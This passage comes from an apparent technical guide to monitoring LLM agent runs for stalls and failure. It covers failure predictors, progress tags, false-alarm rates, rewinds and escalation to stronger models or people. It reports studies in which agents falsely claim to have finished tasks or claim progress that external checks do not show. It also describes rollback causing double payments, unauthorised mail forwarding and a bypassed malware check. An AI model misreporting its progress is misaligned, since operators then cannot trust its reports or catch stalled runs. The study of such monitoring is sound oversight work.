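Most developers have no step labels but know which of their past runs succeeded. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors with only these outcomes as labels, using 62,227 runs from four benchmarks. They convert each step's action, tool, arguments, result and status into weighted word counts. A small recurrent network reads these counts one step at a time, keeps a summary of the run so far, and estimates the risk of failure. The monitor doesn't call a language model while the agent is running.

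The training label depends on a warning horizon *H*. In a run of *T* steps, the label at step *t* is

$$p_t^H = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run failed and } T - t \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *H* = 3, the monitor learns to predict failure within the next three steps. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled positive. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. In the table, lead is the share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

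| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs caught | Lead | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| | Unlimited | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| | Unlimited | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| | Unlimited | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
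| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| | Unlimited | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

Detecting a failure is of little use if the alarm comes at the end of the run. The average WebArena run lasts about nine steps, so a lead of 3.5% of the run is well under one step. One comparison method, which flags unusual patterns of tool use, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with a lead of only 4% to 8%.

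Huang and colleagues also report how well the monitor ranks steps by risk, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A random ranking scores roughly the share of steps that are positive. On TerminalBench, the monitor improved on chance more with a three-step horizon, where it scored 0.556 and 7% of steps are positive, than with an unlimited horizon, where it scored 0.963 and 76% are positive.

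Two τ²-Bench runs show the kind of stall the monitor can detect. In both, the agent was helping a customer whose phone could not send picture messages. One agent solved the problem by changing the network mode from 2G. The other called a nonexistent tool and kept repeating the same repairs without changing the mode. In this second run, the three-step monitor raised its first alarm at step 13 of 20, so the customer service desk would have had seven steps to intervene.

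It is less clear how much of the performance comes from detecting such behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif warn that simple regularities, such as the greater length of failing runs, explain much of the reported performance of failure monitors. A monitor could also learn which tasks are hard. Every task in the test data of Huang and colleagues also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks. A warning near the start of a run might therefore reflect only that agents usually fail that task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. Before adopting such a monitor, a developer should compare it with a baseline that uses only the step number and how often past runs failed the task.

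### How early the evidence appears

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied when signs of failure appear in failed runs. They used three collections of dialogues and two of agent runs. The agent runs came from AppWorld, where the agent operates apps through code, and ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. Three language models read each failed run and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. The models gave high ratings to only 11.3% of turns in AppWorld and 9.5% in ALFWorld, and the first such turn came on average 63% and 69% of the way through, respectively. People who rated 50 of the runs found the same pattern, although the correlation between their ratings and the models' was only 0.49 to 0.74.

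This is a problem for training on final outcomes, because a label of "failed" on every step treats an ordinary login as a sign of trouble. Baidya and colleagues therefore train a second network on whole runs. It gives each turn *k* a risk score *s* and a weight *π*, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the outcome from the weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_{k} \pi_k s_k$$

The network can predict outcomes well only if it puts most of the weight on the few turns that matter, so it learns to identify them without labels for individual turns. The weights depend on the complete run, so a second network learns to estimate them from the steps so far. The final predictor combines the largest contributions with an ordinary prediction. With a simple threshold, this predictor raised the best accuracy from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld. These gains for agent runs are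 modest, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

A separately trained policy then decides when to raise the alarm. The operator sets one number that determines how much accuracy matters relative to speed, so the warning time varies with that setting. At its most accurate setting, the system reached 78.8% on AppWorld and 94.3% on ALFWorld. A frontier model that estimated the probability of failure at every step did about as well, with 78.5% and 96.6%, but had a worse overall trade-off between accuracy and speed. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge on AppWorld also cost about 3 cents per decision, or 90 cents for a 30-step run, and each decision took about 3.5 seconds. The trained monitor cost 0.0025 cents and took about a tenth of a second per decision.

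Huang and colleagues got much worse results from a model judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an AUPRC of 0.107 on TerminalBench, barely above chance, and scored well below their monitor on all four benchmarks. But Baidya and colleagues had optimised their judge's prompt, calibrated its answers and asked whether the run would eventually fail. The DeepSeek judge had no such preparation and was scored on predicting failure within three steps. That requires predicting when the run will end, which is hard without having seen how such runs usually end.

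### Predicted failure and a present stall

A failure predictor estimates whether a run will fail, while a stall detector checks whether the agent is stuck now, so a developer who substitutes one for the other can get alarms at the wrong time. Suppose one agent works sensibly for 39 steps, then loops from step 40 until it reaches its limit at step 100. Another gets stuck from step 10 to step 15, recovers, and solves the task at step 40.

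| Moment | Stalled now? | Fails within 3 steps? | Fails eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, step 20 | No | No | Yes |
| First run, step 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| First run, step 98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second run, step 12 | Yes | No | No |

A monitor with a three-step horizon learns not to flag most of the loop in the first run, because the end of the run is more than three steps away. A monitor with an unlimited horizon learns to flag step 20, when the agent has done nothing wrong. Neither monitor learns to flag the stall in the second run, where a hint at step 12 might have saved a few steps.

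Failure prediction covers runs that a stall detector misses, such as one in which the agent is about to submit a fix to the wrong module. But a predicted failure doesn't indicate what to do, because the task may be too hard, the agent may have misread the request, or a password may be missing. A stall alarm at least shows that the current approach isn't working. Stall detection is therefore better suited to deciding when to redirect an agent, and failure prediction to deciding which runs a person should look at or which tasks should go to a stronger model from the start.

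### The agent's own progress reports

Many agent frameworks let the model decide when a task is finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether models know how far they have got through a task. On the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, they required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted either tag before any action.

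Of the eleven model configurations run on the full set, four usually left out the tag. The other seven included it at least 93% of the time, but not always correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 91% to 99% of checkpoints before acting and 87% to 89% after finishing, but at only 6% to 12% in the middle of the task. Among the five configurations that did worst in mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early.

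Newer models fail at a different stage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48% of those after completion, where it kept reporting the work as unfinished. This result depends on how the harness parses the tags. Astra wrapped its replies in a data format that the original parser rejected, so it scored zero at every stage with that parser.

Wang and colleagues then built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in which they could place a checkpoint at any stage. Six of the seven models in the main experiment scored significantly higher at the end of the task than at earlier stages, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The main problem here was missing reports, as the models often made another tool call instead. A reminder raised the score by at most 9.3 points. Even giving the model the correct stage in its instructions did not generally close the gap.

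In one of their experiments, the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was as incomplete as before, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. An agent that cannot continue may therefore report that it has finished, and an operator looking for stalled runs could miss the stall.

Relying on reports also appears to reduce the number of tasks completed. In a further test with eight models, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower when the harness ended runs according to the agent's progress marker than when it ended them once the agent stopped making tool calls. A missing marker ended 22.7% of the marker runs, while a premature claim of completion ended only 1.6%. Only the marker runs had to follow reporting instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Wang and colleagues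 conclude that a harness should check progress reports against the state of the environment wherever it can, and should not let the report alone control the run.

Even perfectly accurate tags would not identify a stall, because the tag "something changed but not finished" is correct at step 20 and still correct after 40 steps of looping. Asking the agent whether it is improving may not help either. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a paper on monitors that restart agents, cites Park and Choi as showing that an agent can report improvement while external measurements show none.

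An agent's passing remarks can still be good evidence of a stall. In a spreadsheet task from Wei and colleagues' data, the agent noted that it had been clicking on cell A4 repeatedly without success and needed a different approach. It had described its stall correctly, but switching to A5 didn't end it, and several steps later the agent was still writing nearly the same note. A classifier that reads the agent's reasoning can use such remarks, so the harness doesn't have to rely on the agent to act on them.

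### False alarms over a whole run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If the chance of a false alarm at each step is *q* and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a healthy run of *n* steps is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a monitor has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, a 30-step run has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. At the 5% per-step rate implied by the Stuck Monitor's test scores, that chance would be 79%. Keeping the chance for the whole run to 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.17%.

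Waiting for two alarms in a row before stopping a run reduces false stops, but by less than it would if alarms were independent. The Stuck Monitor reads six steps at a time, so two neighbouring windows share five of them, and whatever caused the first false alarm is probably still there at the next step. With independent alarms at a 2% false-alarm rate per step, each of the 29 pairs of neighbouring steps in a 30-step run would have a 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 chance of two false alarms, for a total of about 1%. If half of all false alarms instead continue into the next step and the overall rate is still 2%, about 27% of healthy runs contain an alarm and about 14% contain two in a row. The rule then halves the number of false stops, but it also delays every correct alarm by at least one step.

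It is better to set the threshold from the highest score in each successful run, as with fixed-rule counters. This automatically accounts for correlated alarms, because each run counts once however many alarms it contains. To meet their 10% limit on τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues took 718 successful runs and set the threshold just above the 648th-lowest maximum, so that 70 of the runs would have triggered an alarm.

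The guarantee holds only on average, and only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On τ²-Bench, the target was for 10% of successful runs to trigger an alarm, but 10.8% to 13.1% of successful test runs did, depending on the horizon. *E-valuator* (2025) has the same aim and uses a sequential statistical test. At each step, the test compares the scores so far with those typical of correct and incorrect runs, and it limits the chance of ever flagging a run that would have ended correctly.

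### Validating a detector by letting flagged runs continue

Running a detector without acting on its alarms reveals its false stops, but every stalled run then uses up its budget. A compromise is to let only a random share of the flagged runs continue. At the first alarm, the harness draws a random number and either responds as usual or records the alarm and lets the agent continue with its normal budget. The choice has to be random because picking the runs that look promising would exaggerate the number of false stops.

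Suppose a detector flags 400 of 2,000 runs, the harness lets 200 of the flagged runs continue, and 18 of these succeed. Then about 9% of all flagged runs, or 36 of the 400, would have succeeded if allowed to continue, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. If 964 of the 1,600 unflagged runs also succeeded, the detector would interrupt about 36 of 1,000 potential successes, or 3.6%. The 9% is a measure of how much to trust an alarm, and the 3.6% is the relative drop in the agent's success rate if the detector ended every run it flagged.

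A developer who is worried about cost can let only 10% continue, but will then wait longer for a usable estimate. Runs should continue after an alarm only in environments where a stalled agent can't do damage. Recording the monitor's score with each alarm is also useful. If most of the 18 successes had scores just above the threshold, raising it slightly would prevent most of these false alarms.

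This procedure measures whether the run would have succeeded, not whether it had stalled. An agent can be stuck and then recover, so the alarm can be correct even when ending the run would have been a mistake. To measure stall detection, people should read a sample of runs up to the alarm without knowing how they ended. The sample should include some unflagged runs to reveal stalls that the detector missed.

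Even an accurate detector can make an agent worse if the response to its alarms disrupts runs that were going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple rule for this. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The intervention helps if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which means that

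$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If an intervention rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones, it is worth using only on runs with more than a 25% chance of failing. The same formula applies to flagged runs alone if *p*, *r* and *d* are all measured on those runs. In the example above, *p* would then be 91%.

The paper recommends estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. That is enough to reveal a harmful intervention but not to measure a small benefit. If the agent fails 30 of 100 tasks, a rescue rate of 30% is based on only nine tasks. Agents also succeed and fail partly by chance, so some tasks will change from failure to success even if the intervention does nothing. Running each task several times in both conditions can distinguish these changes from real rescues.

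## Redirecting, restarting or passing the run to a stronger model

When a detector flags a stall, the harness can often respond without involving a person. The right response depends on the cause of the stall, how much good work the run already contains, and how valuable a success would be.

### Ordering the responses

| Response | What the agent sees | What the harness keeps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
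| Warn | A message that it is repeating itself | Everything | The agent acknowledges the loop and continues it |
| Block | A refusal in place of the tool's result | Everything | The repeat was justified, or the agent rewords the call |
| Restart | The original task, perhaps with notes on the failed attempt | Only the notes | The agent loses good work or makes the same mistake again |
| Rewind | Its history up to a checkpoint, plus notes | Work from before the checkpoint | The mistake came earlier, or the harness can't undo it |
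| Stronger model for one step | A new step in its history that it didn't choose | Everything | The weaker model goes back to the loop |
| Stronger model for the rest | Nothing more | Files and history | The stronger model also fails, or inherits a wrong belief |
| End the run | Nothing more | The log and any partial result | The run would have succeeded |

Cheap responses usually come first, but price alone doesn't settle the order. Suppose response A costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and frees the run with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and similarly for B. Trying A first and B only if A fails costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub> on average. This is cheaper than the reverse order when

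$$\frac{p_A}{c_A} > \frac{p_B}{c_B}$$

For example, a warning that costs 1 cent and works 8% of the time should come before a rewind that costs 5 cents and works 30% of the time. But if the agent must run several more steps to show whether the warning worked, and those steps raise the warning's total cost to 2 cents, the rewind should come first. The formula assumes that a failed warning doesn't change the rewind's chance of working.

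A restart can also cost more than a little help from a stronger model. In Wei and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, an average step by the large model Kimi K2.5 cost about as much as eight steps by the small model EvoCUA-8B. At step 20, one step of help is therefore cheaper than having the small model repeat the first 20 steps.

### OpenRouter's ladder

OpenRouter can respond to a loop in four ways, which are observe, block, escalate and stop. The developer sets a threshold for each, and if a streak of repeated calls meets more than one threshold, the strongest response applies. For example, the thresholds might be 2 for observe, 3 for block, 4 for escalate and 6 for stop.

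When the streak reaches the escalation threshold, the software sends the model a notice that a loop was detected, runs one turn on a stronger model and then switches back to the cheap one. The maxEscalations setting caps the number of escalations in a conversation, even if the user pauses and resumes it. Once the cap is reached, the software uses the weaker responses instead.

The software warns about thresholds that can't work together. If a developer enables blocking without stopping, a model can keep retrying the blocked call until it reaches some other limit. If the blocking threshold is higher than the stopping threshold, blocking never happens because the run stops first. A new user message clears a stop but doesn't reset the streaks, so the detector will still catch an agent that goes straight back to its loop.

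None of the four responses restores files to an earlier state. If the agent damaged something while it was looping, the stronger model has to work with the damage.

### Warnings and blocked actions

A warning changes only the text the agent reads, so it can help only if the agent is able to do something different. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 runs that had failed the same requirement in five consecutive submissions. They made two copies of each run and gave both a message that pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. Of the copies that had to continue from the current state, 8% recovered, compared with 30% of those that could also return to an earlier state.

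These agents were badly stuck and had already received feedback after every failed submission, so an earlier warning might work better. The video agent described in the first section gained a lot from warnings, presumably because it often had enough information to answer and only needed to stop searching. A warning probably also helps more if it includes a fact the agent has overlooked, such as "your last three edits all produced the same error".

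Blocking a call is useful when it can't produce anything new. If the agent is waiting for a slow build, enforcing a delay between status checks is better than blocking them. Blocking can also disrupt a run. Zhuang and colleagues tested a separate model that rejected any action it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this reviewer, while GPT-5.4 mini performed about the same. This is only indirect evidence about blocking loops, because the reviewer screened for danger rather than repetition.

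### Restarting and rewinding

A restart gives the agent a clean history and environment, while a rewind returns it to a checkpoint partway through the run. AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the conversation and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges it can't get any further, it chooses a checkpoint from a list that summarises each step and its file changes, and writes a note about what it tried and what to do differently. The harness then restores the files, cuts the history back to the checkpoint and adds the note.

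Zhuang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of requirements, and after each submission a checker reports the first unmet requirement to the agent.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the history | 65.9% |
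| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the agent's history without also restoring the files, or without adding a note about the failed attempt, was worse than not rewinding. If the harness restores only the history, that history no longer matches the current files. Without the note, the agent has no record of the failed attempt and may repeat it.

One task shows why restarting can be worse than rewinding. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalogue without changing six deliberately broken test files. The agent that continued repaired the library, but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate them exactly. The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost the repaired library, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent that rewound went back to just before the catalogue step, kept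 the repair, and finished the task.

The benefit was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. Continuing solved 78.7% of the 89 tasks, rewinding 83.1% and restarting with notes 70.8%, so rewinding solved only four more tasks than continuing. Rewinding has an advantage on MettleBench because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to undo, such as rewriting a project's version history. The researchers set no limit on steps or tokens on either benchmark, so the results don't show how well rewinding would work under a fixed limit. AgentRewind also relies on an outside checker to reveal that the agent is stuck, and many real tasks don't have one.

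A rewind only helps if the obstacle is in something the harness restores. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) checks for this before choosing a checkpoint. If the agent holds a mistaken belief despite contrary evidence in its saved notes, restoring the environment will not correct the belief. The system also gives the model that chooses the checkpoint the number of times the agent has returned to each one without success, which helps prevent a loop of rewinds. The restored state must also still be usable, as *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out. For example, a checkpoint might contain a login that has since expired.

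Rollback is more dangerous when the agent has acted outside the workspace. AgentRewind can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, and an agent that no longer has a record of sending it may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security study of five agent frameworks in which rollback led to a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a bypassed malware check. One remedy is to record a compensating action, such as a refund, for every remote change and carry it out during rollback, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. For a payment, it is safer to give the request an identifier that lets the receiving system reject a duplicate.

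### Finding the step to return to

AgentRewind lets the agent choose its own checkpoint. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model to find the first mistake. The model reads the run at fixed intervals and labels it normal or anomalous. If the run is anomalous, the model also gives the number of the first bad step. The harness can then restore the state before that step and let the agent try again.

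To get training data, the researchers took successful runs and inserted errors, such as a wrong tool call or a pointless loop. A language model then continued each run from the error. This gave them 63,484 runs, half of them faulty, with a known error step for each faulty run. They used the data to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

On held-out runs, the model detected anomalies with a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 82.9%. It named the right step and described the error acceptably in only 53.75% of cases, compared with 9.1% for the best of four small models without this training. When the researchers left all simulated household tasks out of the training data, the model scored 38.25% on those tasks.

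A rollback needs only the step number, so the share of usable rollback points may be higher than 53.75%. But these were inserted errors, which may be easier to locate than a wrong assumption that gradually leads an agent to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues also did not measure whether the agents succeeded after a rollback.

If the harness goes back too far, the agent repeats some good steps, but if it doesn't go back far enough, the mistake remains and the retry will probably fail too. When the steps are easy to repeat and use few resources, it therefore makes sense to go back a little further than the model's guess.

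### When a stronger model is worth its cost

Suppose a run will succeed with probability *p* if the agent carries on and *q* if a stronger model helps. A success is worth *V*, carrying on will cost *c*<sub>stay</sub>, and the help, including all the steps that follow it, will cost *c*<sub>help</sub>. Carrying on has an expected value of *pV* − *c*<sub>stay</sub>, and getting help has an expected value of *qV* − *c*<sub>help</sub>. The harness should therefore escalate when

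$$(q - p)\,V > c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{stay}}$$

The left side is the gain in success probability times the value of success. The right side is the net cost of help, which is the cost of help minus the cost of letting the stalled run continue. If a success is worth $2 and the net cost is 10 cents, help that raises the chance of success from 10% to 40% is worthwhile because it gains 60 cents on average. If help raises the chance only to 12%, it gains 4 cents, which is less than the net cost.

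A benchmark score is likely to overestimate *q*, since the runs that stall tend to be on harder tasks. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) compared two coding models of different sizes. The larger one solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 55.7% of the tasks that the smaller one had failed. Developers should therefore measure *q* on stalled runs.

The harness can compare the other responses in the same way. It can estimate the success probability *q* and remaining cost of a warning, a rewind and a stronger model, and choose the one with the highest expected value. If all of these values are negative, as when the task needs a missing password and *q* is zero, it should end the run.

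### Bayesian self-escalation

The rule needs an estimate of *p* while the agent is still working. Shaikh proposes that a small model continually estimate its own chance of success and hand over to a larger model when the estimate falls too low. The estimate can use signals such as the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. High entropy doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a developer has to learn from past runs how often each signal appears in successes and failures.

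The estimate starts at the model's usual success rate. After each signal *e*, Bayes' rule updates the odds:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}} \times \frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the signal in a run that will succeed, and *f*<sub>0</sub> in one that will fail. Suppose the model usually solves 60% of tasks, odds of 1.5. A signal that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. Another such signal lowers it to 27%. The formula assumes the signals are independent given the outcome. Signals in real text are correlated, so the formula counts some evidence twice and gives probabilities that are too extreme.

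Rearranging the escalation rule gives a threshold for *p*:

$$p < q - \frac{c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{stay}}}{V}$$

This threshold doesn't account for the value of waiting. One more signal may show that the small model is doing fine, and it costs much less than a call to the large model. Shaikh therefore also computes an optimal schedule by working backwards from the last step and checking at each step whether another signal is worth its cost.

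In a simulation of 40,000 queries with 40 steps each, the large model was right 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for escalating to the large model and 0.002 for each small-model step.

| Policy | Correct answers | Computing cost per query | Queries escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Large model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
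| Optimal schedule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple threshold starts at about 0.83, well above the initial estimate of 0.60, so it escalated 62% of queries at the first step. The optimal schedule keeps its threshold below 0.1 until the last step, where it jumps to 0.75. Both policies beat the large model alone, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this because the simulated large model is equally reliable on easy and hard queries, unlike real models.

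The method depends on calibration, meaning that about 70% of runs given a 70% chance of success should succeed. If a run's real chance is 20% but the estimate is 90%, the small model keeps going instead of getting help. Shaikh proves that, with the simple threshold, the average loss is at most *V* times the average gap between the estimated and correct probabilities.

To test what happens when the small model is confidently wrong, Shaikh gave some simulated failures the signals of successes. When 30% of the failures had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed as much help as before. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because these failures have the same signals as real successes.

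### The test with real models

Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 short programming tasks with unit tests. The small model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the large one was the 7-billion-parameter version. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks on its own. With escalation whenever the estimate fell below 50%, the system solved 74.7%. It handed 37% of the tasks to the large model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer.

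This took 30% fewer tokens to reach about 75% accuracy than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to escalate. It also used slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because it abandoned so many unpromising answers. But Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, and the savings come from the small model's cheaper tokens, so the saving in money is probably smaller.

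Confident mistakes appeared here too. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones at first, but the difference shrank and briefly reversed between about 25% and 55% of the way through. The running estimate was less affected because it included the earlier evidence.

This is limited evidence for LLM agents. The models wrote each answer in one go, with no tools or environment, so there were no stalls to detect. The system used a fixed threshold and a fitted estimate based on running averages rather than the Bayesian update and optimal schedule. Shaikh also didn't test on real models how much poor calibration hurts. The method needs token probabilities during generation, which many commercial models don't provide. An agent developer could instead use one of the failure predictors from the previous section, which need only the log, and calibrate its output on past runs.

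### The price of an extra success

Wei and colleagues provide better evidence about agents. In their system, a small model acts by default. The large model chooses the next step when the Stuck Monitor fires, and takes over if a check triggered by the Milestone Monitor fails. The table includes website tasks from WebArena, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Models | Small alone | With escalation | Large alone | Cost per extra success from escalating | Cost per extra success from then using the large model throughout |
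|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 43.3% at $0.022 | 58.2% at $0.051 | 60.1% at $0.132 | $0.19 | $4.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 30.8% at $0.018 | 59.3% at $0.078 | 60.1% at $0.132 | $0.21 | $6.75 |
| EvoCUA-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 43.3% at $0.022 | 55.4% at $0.224 | 58.1% at $0.881 | $1.67 | $24.33 |
| AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2, WebArena | 30.3% at $0.005 | 58.8% at $0.208 | 60.1% at $0.335 | $0.71 | $9.77 |

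In the first row, escalation adds 2.9 cents to the cost of each task and 14.9 percentage points to the success rate, so each extra success costs about 19 cents. Using Kimi for every step adds another 8.1 cents per task but only 1.9 points, or about $4.26 per extra success. By the escalation rule, someone who values a completed task at $1 should escalate but not run Kimi throughout.

The 19-cent estimate is fairly solid because it reflects about 53 extra successes in 359 tasks. The $4.26 estimate is much less certain because it reflects a difference of only about seven tasks, which a repeat of the experiment could easily erase or reverse.

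The choice of large model can matter more than the escalation. On OSWorld, Kimi alone was cheaper and more successful than either small model with help from Sonnet 4.5. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini alone solved 55.0% of tasks for $0.053. Compared with GPT-5 mini alone, AgentTrek-32B with help from GPT-5.2 costs about $4.08 per extra success, not 71 cents. Before building a cascade, a developer should check whether a mid-priced model could handle the tasks alone.

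Wei and colleagues also compared their monitors with having the large model check the run every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and reported the best of these settings. On OSWorld, with EvoCUA-8B and Kimi, the fixed checks reached 55.1% success at $0.07, compared with 58.2% at $0.05 for the monitors. On WebArena, with AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2, the fixed checks reached 52.5% at $0.24, compared with 58.8% at $0.21 for the monitors. The difference in success is more convincing on WebArena, which has about twice as many tasks. Runs there last only about ten steps, so a check every five or seven steps can easily come too late.

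These results don't measure the Stuck Monitor alone. Either monitor alone improved on the small model, but using both worked best. The small model gpt-oss-20b, which repeated itself less than the others, gained more from the milestone checks.

### Advice, takeover and limits on help

A stronger model can give advice, choose a single step or take over the run. Advice takes little of the stronger model's compute and suits an agent that has no new approach to try, but the weaker model still has to carry it out. If an agent already has the right plan but keeps failing to carry it out, as in the earlier spreadsheet task, the stronger model should take over.

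Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), in *BudgetMLAgent*, ran an agent for machine learning tasks on Gemini Pro and used a stronger model, GPT-4, mainly for planning. Gemini could call GPT-4 to plan the next step whenever it judged that it was stuck. The harness also called GPT-4 automatically if Gemini failed three times to give a valid response, or chose an action that it had already repeated three times in a row. Both kinds of call counted towards a limit of five per run, after which the harness removed the GPT-4 option from Gemini's prompt.

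The system succeeded in 32.95% of runs at an average cost of $0.054, while GPT-4 alone succeeded in 22.72% at $0.931. The $0.054 average is based on free access to Gemini and would be $0.120 at the paid rate. Gandhi and colleagues also gave each part of their system a specialised prompt, so the higher success rate isn't due to GPT-4's help alone. These models are now old, but limiting calls is still a useful design.

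A limit makes sense because each failed call is evidence that the helper can't solve the problem. Suppose the helper can rescue 60% of stalled runs, and each call rescues such a run half the time. The first call has a 30% chance of working. That chance drops to about 21% after one failure and 8% after three. The harness should stop calling when the next call's chance of success no longer justifies its price.

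The large model also needs a record of the run so far. Wei and colleagues convert the small model's recent steps into the large model's format, so that the large model can continue as if it had taken those steps itself. Shaikh recommends passing on the partial reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and any evidence collected, as ordinary text. The cost of help must then include the tokens that the large model reads.

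It may be better to hand over a stalled run without some of the weaker model's reasoning. In the AgentRewind experiments, agents did much worse when the failed attempt stayed in their history, even though the harness had restored the files. A stronger model could be misled in the same way. A safer handover would contain the task, the current state, the tool results and a list of what has failed, with the weaker model's explanations marked as guesses.

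### Helpers that intervene too often

The stronger model could also watch the run and decide when to step in. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a tutoring setting. A small model played the student and worked on 1,500 debugging tasks, maths problems and brain teasers. One of four stronger models, as the teacher, read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could intervene once.

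The teachers intervened in 90% of cases, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the cases that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B in all of them. Asking the models to intervene only if truly necessary gave similar results. On a sample of 30 brain teasers, people intervened in 74% of cases, compared with 94% for the models. People also waited much longer and were less likely to give away the full solution.

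The interventions helped on average, turning a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of the cases where a teacher stepped in and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But the student started with an accuracy of only 43%, which left many mistakes to fix. These figures imply that the teachers rescued somewhat over 40% of failing attempts and ruined about 13% to 15% of successful ones. By the formula from the previous section, a helper like this improves accuracy only if the agent fails more than about a quarter of the time. It would make a stronger agent less accurate, and the operator would still pay for every intervention.

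The teachers were much more selective when they saw the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right. They then intervened in 54% of cases, but in less than 3% of those the student would have solved. A live helper can't know the outcome, so it won't be as selective. But a separate detector can decide when to call the helper, and the harness can show the helper the full run so far, rather than a short extract, and let it reply that the agent should carry on.

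Teo and colleagues studied short reasoning problems, and a teacher may have good reasons to step in that don't apply to an agent's supervisor. A model may therefore interrupt a coding agent less often than their results suggest. A developer can check this by asking the helper about a sample of runs that later succeeded and counting how often it would have stepped in.

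## Letting the agent stop and hand over to a person

When a run needs something that no model can supply, such as a missing password, the agent should stop and report what help it needs. Over-persistence means continuing after evidence from the run shows that outside help is required, while a premature handoff means stopping before trying the available recovery steps. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with ImpasseBench, a benchmark of coding tasks in deliberately broken environments.

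### How ImpasseBench blocks a task

The researchers took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python repositories. They injected one fault at a time, called a blocker, usually into the environment around the task. The twelve blockers fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
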